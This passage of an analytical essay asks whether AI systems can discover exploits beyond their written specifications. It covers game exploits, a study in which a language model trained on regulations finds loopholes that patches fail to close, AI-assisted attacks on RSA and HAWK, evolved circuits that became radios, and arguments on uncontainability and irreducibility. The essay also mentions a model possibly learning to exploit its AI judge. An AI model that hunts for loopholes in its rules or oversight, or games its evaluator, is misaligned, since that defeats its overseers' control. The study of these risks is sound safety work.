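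Gwern argues that such gaps must exist unless someone carefully engineers them away. If a computer implements permission to read a file as a series of bits, then at some level there is no permission, only circuits switching one way or another. This is a good reason to expect gaps, but it doesn't prove that anyone can reach them, because there may be no sequence of inputs that sets the bits wrongly. A programmer can check every case in a game as small as tic-tac-toe, but nobody has done anything comparable for most large programs.

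Gwern thinks expertise can even get in the way, because experts have more to unlearn. A blind process such as evolution has no preconceptions about what a wall is, so it tries things an expert would dismiss.

Speedrunners need no superhuman intelligence to find exploits. They have full access to the program, a clear goal and a lot of patience. The designers of Mega Man 2 could presumably have found the same tricks if they had spent years looking. An exploit found by a machine is therefore not necessarily a sign that it has abilities its makers cannot match. A machine's advantage here is that it can search much more, and for less money.

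### Schneier's condition

In *When AIs Start Hacking*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2021) expected AI systems to move on from games to social, economic and political systems. But before an AI system can start looking for an exploit, he wrote, someone has to formalise all the rules of the environment in a way the computer can understand, and the system needs a goal and some feedback on how well it is doing. Chess and simulators provide all of this, which is why most known exploits came from simulated environments. Schneier thought that the ambiguity of most other systems would protect them in the near term.

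He saw tax codes and financial markets as the likely next targets, because their rules are fairly precise and almost everything in them is digital. He wrote that nobody knew whether an AI system with the whole US tax code would find dozens of new loopholes or thousands. A game developer who commented on the essay already used AI to find holes in games and found it very good at this, but doubted that the skill would carry over to the real world.

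### Loopholes in written regulations

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models would find loopholes in written regulations. They built 72 simulated environments in domains such as finance, healthcare and immigration. Thirty-two use real rules, including those on insider trading, bankruptcy, drug patents, airline tickets and the salary cap in American professional basketball. People had found loopholes in all of these rules, and amendments had later closed them. The researchers removed the amendments to see whether a model would rediscover the loopholes. Another 20 environments contain loopholes that the researchers planted with the help of a language model. The last 20 move the planted loopholes to invented worlds, such as a magical academy, so that a model can't rely on what it remembers about real institutions.

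The model looking for loopholes was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It read the regulation and the scoring system and wrote a plan in ordinary language. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, matched the plan to a fixed list of actions, worked out their effects from a written description of the simulated world and calculated a score. Qwen never saw the list or the description, and nobody told it to look for loopholes.

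Training ran for ten rounds of six plans each and made plans like the high-scoring ones more likely. After each round, Gemini wrote a patch for every loophole that had worked, and Qwen had to follow the patches from then on.

In the airline environment, a traveller earned one point for every dollar saved and fifty for arriving. One of Qwen's plans used hidden-city tickets, where the traveller buys a cheaper ticket to a farther city with a layover at the real destination, then skips the last flight. The plan recommended taking only carry-on luggage, because checked bags would go on to the final city, and leaving frequent-flyer numbers off such bookings. The plan matched nine of the ten countermeasures on the researchers' list. Travellers have shared these tricks online for years, so Qwen may have learned them in training rather than worked them out.

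The table gives the share of known loopholes that each method found, averaged over the environments. Every method had the same budget of plans.

| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Planted loopholes in invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many plans at once, no training or patches | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting with the patches, no training | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
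| Evolutionary search over plans | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Training with the patches | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

The trained model found 61.25% of the loopholes in real regulations, 7.5 percentage points more than the untrained model, Qwen, found just by writing many plans. In the worlds the researchers invented, the trained model did worse than the untrained one. Most of the ability therefore seems to have been in Qwen before the experiment began. Memory of real cases can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen also found more than half of the loopholes in the invented worlds. Training on the real regulations also helped with the planted loopholes. At its best point, a model trained that way beat one trained directly on the planted loopholes by more than 15 percentage points, although choosing the best point afterwards inflates the result.

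The study's main weakness is its reliance on Gemini, which scored the plans during training, wrote the patches, and at the end judged which plans exploited the same loophole that a real amendment had closed. A blind spot in Gemini could affect all three steps. To check the final judgments, the researchers had two people label 100 plan-amendment pairs, with a third to settle disagreements. Gemini agreed with the people's verdict on 93. The first two people had agreed with each other on only 83, so the question is often hard for humans too. In three cases, Gemini counted a plan as exploiting a loophole even though the plan did what the amendment required.

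Qwen might also have learned to exploit Gemini by writing plans that Gemini overrates. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen could not reliably tell which of two plans Gemini would score higher. This is only partly reassuring, because training can push a model towards what a judge scores highly without enabling the model to identify it. A match with an old amendment also does not prove that a plan would have worked on a real regulator. The evidence is weakest for the 12.8% of distinct plans for real regulations that matched no known amendment, because there is no historical record to check them against. Liu and colleagues regard their results as evidence that the mechanism exists, not as a measure of the damage it could do.

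Schneier's condition still holds in a weaker form. Qwen could work from regulations in plain English, so the rules no longer have to be formal for a model to search them. But Qwen had a goal and feedback only because people had turned each regulation into a scoring system and a simulated world. Outside the simulation, someone with a clever tax scheme may wait years to learn from an audit or a court ruling whether it works.

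In five of the environments, the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100. Scores mostly peaked early, but new loopholes kept appearing. The airline environment ended with 65 loopholes and 54 patches. Many patches banned particular wording without fixing the underlying weakness, so later plans could use the same trick in more compliant language. Liu told *Science* that society "can't ever be patched to a perfect status", according to SingularityHub.

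### New attacks on published encryption

Encryption schemes are a better test than regulations in one respect, because their rules are exact and anyone can check whether an attack works. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published the RSA scheme in the 1970s. A user's public key includes the product of two large secret prime numbers, and anyone who can recover the primes can read the user's messages and forge the user's signature. Experts have known this from the start, but they have never known the least amount of computation an attack would need.

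In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to attack 1024-bit RSA keys with fewer resources than known methods required. One method forges signatures and the other factors the keys, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. This is an old key size, in which the number to be factored has about 309 decimal digits. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

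Cryptographers have had nearly fifty years and strong incentives to find weaknesses in RSA, so finding a new one is more impressive than finding a bug in a flight simulator. However, the agents had expert help, and more efficient attacks on an outdated key size fall far short of breaking RSA.

More unforeseen consequences may emerge. The US National Security Agency has advised moving immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist even quantum computers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, writes that unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the advice. He adds that some people consider the coverage overblown and that, as far as he understands, nobody has "cracked" today's encryption.

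People can defend themselves by switching schemes even if they aren't as capable as the machine that found the weakness, but the new schemes can also have unforeseen weaknesses. HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, is one of the remaining candidates in a US competition to set new standards. A researcher at Anthropic, working with the AI model Claude Mythos Preview, developed an attack that halves HAWK's effective key size. If breaking a scheme takes 2ᵏ steps, halving k reduces the number of steps to its square root, for example from 2¹²⁸ to 2⁶⁴.

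## What a written specification leaves out

The attack on HAWK follows from mathematics that HAWK's designers published. But to sign a message, someone has to run the scheme as a program on a chip, and the chip has properties that the published description omits, such as how long each step takes and how much power it draws.

There is also more beneath the health byte's eight digits. In the game's source code, a hit is one line that subtracts 1 from health. The computer carries out that line as a few machine instructions, which copy the byte from memory, subtract 1 and copy the result back. Each instruction sets off a pattern of switching in the processor's circuits, which consist of transistors. Physically, there are only electric charges moving through silicon, and engineers count a high voltage as 1 and a low voltage as 0.

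A specification is complete only at one abstraction layer. A game's source code determines how a hit changes a character's health, but only if the machine instructions work properly, which in turn requires working circuits. Suppose a character has 3 health, stored as 00000011. If a cosmic ray flips the first digit, the stored value becomes 10000011 and the character has 131 health, even though no rule in the game's code turns 3 into 131.

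Premise 1 therefore needs a qualification. People can completely specify chess, because it is the same game on any computer, or without one. They can also completely specify what a program does in terms of its programming language. But nobody has a complete specification of a program running on a particular machine in a particular room.

This gap matters to the argument only if it contains something useful. Two experiments with evolved electronic circuits show that it can.

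### Thompson's tone detector

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, evolved a circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulation. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small cells whose connections and logical functions software can set. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid, configured by 1,800 bits.

The circuit had to tell two tones apart, one of 1,000 cycles per second and the other of 10,000, by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be trivial with a clock, since the circuit could time the cycles, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. A signal passes through a cell in a few billionths of a second, while a cycle of even the faster tone lasts about 100,000 billionths. Many people thought the task was impossible.

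Evolution began with 50 random configurations. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and added up the output voltage over each burst. The score was

(1/10) × | k₁ × S₁ − k₂ × S₁₀ |

where S₁ is the total for the five slow bursts and S₁₀ the total for the five fast ones. Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂, which are almost equal, so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero. The best configuration passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 places went to offspring of the higher-scoring configurations, with an average of 2.7 random changes each. Each test took five seconds, and the whole run took two to three weeks.

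The best of the first 50 circuits put out 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best circuit was more or less copying its input. Some of the later waveforms would have looked absurd to a digital designer. But by about generation 4,100, the output was perfect as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope, an instrument that plots voltage over time.

Thompson then worked out which cells mattered by holding the outputs of as many as possible constant without harming the result. The circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no path of wires to the output, yet holding one of them constant made the circuit work much worse. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

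When Thompson and a colleague later examined how the circuit measured time, they could detect no activity while the input was high. Yet within 200 billionths of a second after the input dropped, the circuit responded correctly to how long it had been high. Their best guess was that an electric charge slowly built up or drained away somewhere that the circuit diagram did not show. The circuit did not work in a digital simulation, or when they rebuilt it from separate chips.

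These effects are possible because the cells are digital only by convention. Designers get reliable 0s and 1s from transistors by following rules, such as letting a signal feed back into its own path only at set times. Thompson did not impose those rules, so evolution could use anything else the transistors do.

However, the circuit suited only the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked over the range of about 10°C that the chip had experienced during the run, but when Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output wavered on one of the tones. On another part of the same chip, the best configuration scored about 7% lower, though evolution restored perfect performance within 100 generations. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports that a tone detector also evolved on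 a current chip.

### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes the second experiment, which was meant to produce an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 cycles per second. Engineers usually set the rate with a capacitor, which stores charge and releases it through a resistor. Layzell supplied ten transistors and a board of programmable switches that could connect them in any combination, but no capacitors.

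A program took 20 readings of each circuit over two thousandths of a second and scored it on how close its frequency was to the target and how little the frequency varied. Random arrangements of transistors almost never oscillate, so at first evolution had nothing to build on. To address this, Layzell also gave credit for a strong output signal, even if it was only noise.

Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well even though their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory, and that the waves happened to be stable enough during the readings to earn a good score.

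A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current from it. The metal tracks printed on the board served as the aerial, and an open switch connected to them, with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, provided the input. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone's hand came near.

Other circuits depended on nearby equipment. In earlier experiments, some stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope used to observe them, because current had been reaching ground through it. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, which no description of the ten transistors and switchboard would have included.

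In these experiments, the designers' description of the equipment left out details that mattered. The circuits had no model of what they exploited, and neither did the creatures that evolved in simulated worlds. Bird and Layzell compare the circuits to a device that the cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958, a dish of iron salts in which metal threads grew between electrodes. Pask gave the dish more current whenever it responded as he wanted, and in about half a day it grew a structure that could distinguish between tones of 50 and 100 cycles per second.

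A system with a perfect copy of the written rules would not have found the radio by reasoning, because the radio does not follow from those rules. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not practically have produced it either. A simulation's programmer has to decide in advance which outside influences can affect the circuit, and nobody would have thought to include radio waves from the office computers. Evolution found the radio because it tested every circuit on physical equipment. According to Premise 2, a system can derive new consequences without outside data, but this surprise came entirely from outside data.

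Evolution also had unusually direct control of the hardware in both experiments because it could rewire the circuits. An AI system on an ordinary processor can only issue instructions that the processor accepts. Those instructions also have physical effects, but the system has far fewer ways to combine those effects.

### What a proof about software covers

Programmers can rule out many surprises at one layer by proving that they can't happen. Suppose the game's designer tries to prove that a hit never raises a character's health. The proof has to cover all 256 values of the byte. Subtracting 1 lowers health in 255 cases, but when health is 0 it wraps around to 255, so the proof fails and exposes the bug. Testing would reveal the bug only if someone tried that case.

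The best-known example of such a proof concerns seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with one another. It is small for a kernel, at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code according to Heiser (2026). Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's code, written in the programming language C, behaves as its specification requires, and a computer checked the proof. They assumed that the compiler, which translates C into machine code, was correct. Later work removed that assumption for some processors by checking the machine code itself. Further proofs show that a program running on seL4 can't alter another program's data without authorisation if the system is set up correctly.

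seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains. The hardware has to work as the formal model predicts, and within its operating conditions. The proofs take for granted about 340 lines written directly in the processor's own instructions, along with some 1,200 lines that start the kernel up. They also assume that no device misbehaves by writing to memory without going through the processor. The proof that secrets can't leak covers only the channels that the model includes, and the developers know that it leaves some out. For example, a program might learn something about another from how long an operation takes.

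The kernel's record fits this list. The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. In the same period, small defects turned up in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the parts that rely on assumptions about the hardware. The list of assumptions is a good starting point both for a system looking for exploits and for the people defending against it.

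Researchers are gradually replacing assumptions with theorems, though each theorem still depends on a model of a lower layer of the system. Sillitoe (2026) reports in *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* that, in July 2026, seL4's start-up code was still unverified and verification for multicore processors was in progress. Sillitoe adds that a kernel can meet its specification exactly and still respond too late, so timing needs a separate guarantee. Sison (2026) describes work to prove that seL4 prevents information leaks through timing, provided that the hardware offers suitable operations. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) concerns another kernel, xv6, which AI agents help to verify.

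*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 experiment on a compression program that AI agents had written. The agents had proved, in the Lean language, that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. Another AI agent, given the program without the proofs, attacked it with more than 105 million tests. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two bugs outside the proof. One was in a part of the program that nobody had verified. The other was in the software that every Lean program runs on, where a very large number could wrap around to a small one.

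Proof checkers are software too, and in July Lean (2026) fixed a fault that could let a malicious program pass off a false statement as proved.

### Rich domains and strong uncontainability

How much an AI system could discover beyond its written specification depends partly on how well people understand what the specification leaves out. Yudkowsky has proposed two terms for thinking about this.

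He calls a domain *rich*, relative to human intelligence, to the extent that it meets two conditions. The space of possible strategies is too large and irregular for people to search through all the best ones, and people can't easily use what they know about how the domain works to rule events out. Chess as an abstract game clearly meets the first condition. It meets the second only in part, because people can use the rules to rule some things out. For instance, White can never legally have ten queens, since White starts with one queen and eight pawns.

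Chess in a real room is much richer than the abstract game. A player can annoy the opponent, bribe the referee or move a piece while nobody is looking. Yudkowsky also lists forcing badly designed circuits to act as a radio. He ranks real-world tic-tac-toe as richer than abstract Go, although a child can master abstract tic-tac-toe. He thinks almost all real-world problems are rich or might be, because most things in the world affect many others.

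An agent is *strongly uncontainable* in a domain if it can think of and carry out strategies that depend on parts of the world people can't yet model. Even if someone described such a strategy to them exactly, people would not expect it to work until they learned further facts.

Yudkowsky gives the example of a tenth-century person who wants to keep a house cool. That person could suggest building somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room, but could not suggest an air conditioner. An air conditioner compresses a gas, which heats it, and releases that heat outdoors. The fluid then expands and becomes cold enough to absorb heat from the room. Someone who did not know how pressure affects temperature, or that electricity can drive a motor, would see no reason for the machine to work, even with a complete blueprint.

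AlphaZero's advantage over a grandmaster lies within rules the grandmaster fully knows. A grandmaster who doesn't see the point of a quiet queen move can play out the continuations and discover why it works. Similarly, if a system's plan stays within rules its designers wrote, they can at least run it and see what happens. They can't rely on this if the plan depends on a layer that their specification omits.

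The evolved circuits fall just short of strong uncontainability. An engineer who saw only the wiring of the radio circuit would not have expected a good score. But Bird and Layzell knew the physics of radio, so they could identify the cause once they examined the circuit. The tone detector remained partly unexplained even after detailed analysis, although nothing about it suggested new laws of physics. A real air-conditioner case would require people not to know the relevant physical laws.

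Yudkowsky gives arguments both for and against expecting such cases. Human psychology is complicated and partly unknown, and the weaknesses people have found in it so far were often surprising. People in the tenth century also could not have anticipated the methods of the twentieth, and for us to anticipate future methods, we would have to be the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

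His main counter-argument is that people understand some domains well. Chemists have measured the rules of chemistry very precisely and know how they arise from the behaviour of molecules, so people can be confident that no agent, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. He also sees the apparent absence of aliens as weak evidence that even a sufficiently advanced civilisation could not travel faster than light, because such travel would make it even harder to explain why none has arrived.

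The chemistry argument seems right to me as far as it goes, and Thompson's chip offers a small example of it.

The chip's makers had arranged all its internal connections to run in one direction, so that no configuration could join two outputs and damage it. Thompson could therefore let evolution try about 250,000 configurations on the real hardware without checking any first. It was known from the start that no circuit could damage the chip in this way, even though nobody could have predicted what the winning circuit would do.

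Such limits require knowledge of the layer where the danger lies. The rules of chess prevent a player from having ten queens, but not from bribing the referee. Yudkowsky suggests assuming a probability of at least one in three that a superintelligence is uncontainable, unless its options are extremely simple. He offers this as a working definition of his claim, not as a figure calculated from evidence.

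### Hibbard's prediction

An AI system can learn about its surroundings from observation, so it does not have to depend on what its designers wrote down. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) predicted that future AI systems would differ from those of the time because their models of the environment would be learned instead of designed, and would become more complex than the models in human minds.

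Hibbard's example of the older kind was Google's self-driving car. The car might measure its distance from a stop sign as 9.31 metres, more precisely than a passenger could estimate it, but its model contained nothing about the office where the passenger worked. Engineers had designed most of that model, so they could anticipate most situations and build in safe responses. Hibbard illustrated the newer kind with an imaginary company called Omniscience, which gives everyone an electronic companion and learns from their conversations how billions of people influence one another. No person could understand the resulting model or write detailed safeguards into it.

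Hibbard's mathematics suggests why learned models would grow. In one version, the agent models its environment with the program q that maximises

P(h | q) × 2^(−|q|)

where h is everything the agent has done and observed, P(h | q) is the probability that the program gives to those observations, and |q| is the program's length in binary digits. A program that is ten digits longer wins only if it makes the observations more than 1,024 times as probable. If it makes each observation just 1% more probable, it takes the lead after 697 observations. A system with billions of observations can therefore justify a far more detailed model than one with a few hundred. Hibbard acknowledges that finding the best program by exhaustive search would be impractically slow.

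The first half of the prediction has come true. MuZero learned its own models of board games and Atari games, and today's language models get most of their knowledge from text rather than from engineers writing it in. Hibbard also said that a system trained only to choose good actions must implicitly encode knowledge of its environment. Ten years later, Richens and colleagues proved a version of this for sufficiently general agents.

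The evidence for the second half is patchier. AlphaZero learned chess concepts that went beyond what grandmasters knew, but MuZero's models of Atari games appear to be inaccurate, which suggests that a learned model can be hard for people to read without being better than theirs. Learned models can also be readable, since a programmer can inspect Gemini's Python game programs line by line. None of these cases involves a model of a whole society like the one Hibbard imagined, and there is no agreed way to measure the complexity of a person's mental model.

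## The cost of working out what the rules imply

The rules of chess are a complete description of the game, and every chess program contains them, yet nobody knows whether White can force a win. The answer follows from the rules, but working it out takes more computing power than anyone has.

### Three games by number

To solve a game is to prove how it ends when both sides play perfectly. The table compares three games.

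| Game | Possible positions | Time to visit them all at a billion per second | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5,478 | 5 millionths of a second | Solved by hand: a draw |
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ | 16,000 years | Solved in 2007: a draw |
| Chess | about 10⁴⁷ | 3 × 10³⁰ years | Unsolved |

A person looking at one position per second could go through every position in tic-tac-toe in an hour and a half. Solving checkers took Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta 18 years, with dozens of computers running almost continuously. The team first worked backwards from finished games to find the correct result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. Then it searched forwards from the start of the game until the lines of play reached positions in that database. To prove that a player can at least draw, the search needs only one good reply to each of the opponent's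 moves, so it can skip the others. The forward search and the database together took about 10¹⁴ calculations, a five-millionth of the number of positions in checkers.

Samuel correctly calculated that one method for checkers would take 10²¹ centuries, but an estimate for one method doesn't set a minimum for all methods. Nobody needed to use his, because different orders of moves often lead to the same position, and most positions turn out not to matter for the proof.

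The same saving would not be enough for chess. A five-millionth of 10⁴⁷ positions is still 2 × 10⁴⁰, which would take 6 × 10²³ years to check at a billion per second. Chess databases cover every position with up to seven pieces, but a game starts with 32.

### Chess on larger boards

A much better method for chess may exist, since nobody has proved otherwise. But in 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved a limit for a version of chess played on a board of n by n squares, with more pieces and without the rule that allows a draw after fifty uneventful moves. Any method for telling who wins from every possible position in this version needs time that grows exponentially with the size of the board.

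Their proof builds on the 1965 theorem by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns that computers can solve more problems if they have more time. Imagine a program called Contrarian, whose input is the text of any program that answers yes or no. If the text is n characters long, Contrarian runs the program on that text for up to 2ⁿ steps and then gives the opposite answer. Suppose a faster program always gave the same answers as Contrarian but needed only n³ steps. If its text were at least ten characters long, 2ⁿ would be larger than n³, so Contrarian would have time to run the faster program on its own text to the end and give the opposite answer. The two programs would then disagree, so no such faster program can exist. The same argument works for n⁴ or any other fixed power of n, because 2ⁿ eventually overtakes them all, and a program whose text is too short can be padded with blank lines.

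Fraenkel and Lichtenstein then showed how to translate any problem that a computer can solve in exponential time, including Contrarian's, into a position on a large chessboard. White wins from that position exactly when the answer to the problem is yes. The translation is quick, so a fast way to judge every chess position would also be a fast way to match Contrarian. Since there is no fast way to match Contrarian, there is no fast way to judge every chess position.

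This proof does not depend on any unproved assumption, so no discovery by a person or an AI system will overturn it. It does not apply to the ordinary board, whose size is fixed, and it concerns only the hardest positions. A position with checkmate in one move, for example, is easy to judge on a board of any size.

### Questions that no program can always answer

Contrarian stops each program after a set number of steps. Without that limit, a similar trick proves that some questions about programs have no general method of solution, however much time is available. Turing published the best-known case, the halting problem, in 1936.

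Suppose a program H could determine, for any program and any input, whether the program would eventually stop. Then someone could write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program stops when run on its own text. If H returns yes, D loops forever, and if H returns no, D stops. When D is run on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

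Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to almost every question about what programs do. Suppose a program could detect whether any given program ever prints the word "launch". To find out whether a program P stops, someone could write a new program that runs P with its printing switched off and then prints "launch". The new program prints the word only if P stops, so the detector would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument works for any property of a program's output that some programs have and others lack.

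These theorems rule out a method that works for every program, but particular programs can often be analysed. A program that counts down from ten clearly stops, and the proofs about the seL4 kernel settle much harder questions about thousands of lines of code. An analysis tool can also be useful even if it sometimes returns "don't know". Real computers also have limited memory. A program with 300 bits of memory and no outside input can be in only 2³⁰⁰ different states, so if it runs for more steps than that, it has repeated a state and will never stop. In principle, this settles the question for every such program, but 2³⁰⁰ is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so the obstacle is again the amount of computation required.

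A program doesn't have to be long to be hard to analyse. Consider one that goes through the whole numbers in turn. For each number n, it adds up the divisors of n, and it stops if the total is greater than

H + e^H × ln H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

For 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the formula gives about 28.3, so the program carries on. Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that it runs forever if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, is true. Until the hypothesis was proved with AI in November 2026, nobody knew whether the program would ever stop, even though a student could write it in ten minutes.

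### Rule 30

The physicist Stephen Wolfram, who founded the company behind the software Mathematica, thinks that this sort of difficulty is normal. His favourite example is a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells with a rule for producing the next row. Under Rule 30, as Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30* explains, each new cell depends on the three cells above it. The new cell is black if the cell above and to the left is black and the other two are white, or if the cell above and to the left is white and at least one of the others is black. Here are the first six rows, starting from one black cell (#):

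```
. . . . . # . . . . .
. . . . # # # . . . .
. . . # # . . # . . .
. . # # . # # # # . .
. # # . . # . . . # .
# # . # # # # . # # #
```

The left side of Rule 30's pattern settles into regular stripes, but the right side never does. The center column passes the standard tests of randomness, and Mathematica used the rule for many years to generate random whole numbers.

Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if nobody can find its outcome much faster than by running it. Computing the middle cell of row n by the obvious method takes about n² cell updates, or a trillion for row one million. The starting state is known exactly, unlike in a weather forecast, and the rule fits in a sentence, so the only difficulty is the amount of computation.

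Other cellular automata have shortcuts. Under Rule 90, a new cell is black if exactly one of its upper left and upper right neighbours is black. Anyone can find the colour of any cell in row one billion of the resulting pattern by comparing two binary numbers of at most 30 digits, without computing the rows in between.

Rule 30 may have a shortcut too. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered a prize for settling whether the nth middle cell can be found with substantially less work than running the rule step by step. According to *Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler*, no one has yet proved whether the middle column ever starts to repeat. Wolfram's standard example of irreducibility therefore lacks a proof. He bases his general argument for irreducibility on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that nearly all processes that aren't obviously simple perform equally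 sophisticated computations. If the principle holds, a brain or a computer has no general way to jump ahead of them. Wolfram concedes in *A New Kind of Science* that the principle "might not be true".

The theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns is firmer and narrower. It proves that some computations have no large shortcut, but Contrarian is an artificial example. No theorem establishes whether hurricanes, markets or neural networks are irreducible in the same way.

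### Wolfram's conclusion and the debate of 2024

Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that even after an AI system finds the rules of a system, it has to do the computation to work out what they imply, like everyone else. AI therefore can't "solve" science in one go, however capable it becomes.

The same limit applies to people who want to foresee what an AI system will do. Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, argues that if the behaviour of an AI system or its environment is irreducible, nobody can write rules that guarantee the system will never do anything bad. The only way to rule out surprises altogether is to build a reducible system, which can't use the full power of computation. This goes a little too far, because Wolfram also accepts that people can be sure of particular features of an irreducible system. One such feature could be that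 it never writes to a certain part of memory, and the seL4 proofs establish guarantees of roughly that kind.

Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussed AI risk for four hours on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk in 2024. New Savanna's *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk [Machine Learning Street Talk]* (2024) reports that Wolfram returned to irreducibility throughout. He also said he had long been used to computers being smarter than he was, and regarded the universe as smarter too. Yudkowsky had a more specific worry, that a capable system with goals people had not intended would kill everyone. In a review, *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, a listener complains that Wolfram kept asking what words like "bad" and "goal" meant instead of asking whether people would survive. One commenter on the review tentatively suggested that Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on irreducibility.

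The commenter seems to be right. Irreducibility makes the details of a system's behaviour hard to foresee, but not necessarily the outcome. An amateur playing AlphaZero cannot predict its moves but can predict that it will win. And if Wolfram is right that no one can foresee what a rich system will do, then its designers cannot foresee it either, which should give them little reassurance.

### Out-computing a rival

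A system can outdo people without overcoming irreducibility if it gets further than they do. AlphaZero wins at chess even though neither it nor its opponents can work out all the consequences of the rules.

The benefit of extra computing power depends on how fast the work grows as a machine computes further ahead. Suppose one machine can update a billion cells of Rule 30 per second and another can update a thousand. In a minute, the faster machine can find the middle cell of about row 245,000, and the slower one can find that of about row 245. A million times the computing power lets it compute a thousand times as far ahead. In a game where looking one move further ahead multiplies the work by ten, the same advantage adds only six moves. That would decide most games of chess, but the machine's foresight would still be limited.

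Shortcuts can matter more than speed. According to Wolfram, every irreducible system contains infinitely many *pockets of reducibility*, features that one can predict without running the whole process, such as the stripes on the left of Rule 30. He sees science and technology as the discovery of such pockets. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, he writes that a bigger brain could not overcome irreducibility, but it might use more pockets at once and so have a more precise model of the world. An AI system could outrun its designers in this way without breaking any limit that Wolfram describes.

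Whether AI systems are good at finding pockets is an empirical question. Wolfram trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton with both simple and complicated regions. Given the top half of each pattern, the network had to predict the bottom half. It got the simple regions basically right and the complicated ones only roughly, and small errors grew as the prediction went on. But the network was small and had to predict the pattern without running the rule. Wolfram notes that an AI system that can run the rule will predict everything, though this takes a great deal of computation. The language models that write and run their own game simulators already work this way.

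### The best program for a given machine

If no agent can work out everything, perfect play is the wrong standard to judge agents by. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, compare four standards that a designer might aim for:

- *Perfect rationality* means always taking the action with the best expected result, given what the agent has observed. Since choosing takes time, no agent can do this except in trivial environments.
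- *Calculative rationality* means eventually arriving at the choice that was right when the agent started thinking. A chess program could meet this standard and take 10⁵⁰ times too long.
- *Metalevel rationality* means also choosing the best things to think about before each decision. But that choice takes time as well, and it is often harder than the original problem.
- *Bounded optimality* means running the best program that the agent's machine can run.

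In symbols, a bounded-optimal program l* for a machine M in an environment E is

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L_M

Here L_M is the set of all programs that can run on M, and V is how well the agent does with program l, including any losses from answering late.

For example, suppose a player has ten seconds per move and forfeits if it takes longer. Program A would always win if it had a minute per move. Program B needs 9 seconds and wins 80% of its games, and program C needs 1 second and wins 60%. If these are the only programs available, B is bounded-optimal. On a machine ten times as fast, A needs only 6 seconds and becomes the best choice. On a machine ten times as slow, B would take 90 seconds, which leaves C. The rules of the game and the player's knowledge of them are the same in all three cases.

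Russell and Subramanian built provably bounded-optimal agents for a simple class of machines, with automated mail sorting as their example. Nobody can currently do the same for chess, let alone for a system as complicated as a language model. Bounded optimality is still a better standard than perfect rationality for the argument about outrunning designers. A system with a complete specification and a slow processor may be doing as well as it can and still lose to its designers. A system's abilities can also grow without any new knowledge of the rules, if it gets faster hardware or somebody finds a better program for the hardware it has.

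### A barrier that was only a conjecture

People sometimes find better programs where experts had assumed that none existed. The problem called 3-SAT asks whether a list of conditions can all be true together. Each condition requires at least one of three options, such as "invite Ann, or invite Ben, or don't invite Carl". The obvious method is to try every combination. With n people to invite or leave out, there are 2ⁿ combinations, or about 10³⁰ for 100 people. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes a method from 1985 that takes about 1.618ⁿ steps, or 8 × 10²⁰ for 100 people. That is about a billion times fewer steps, but the number still grows exponentially with n.

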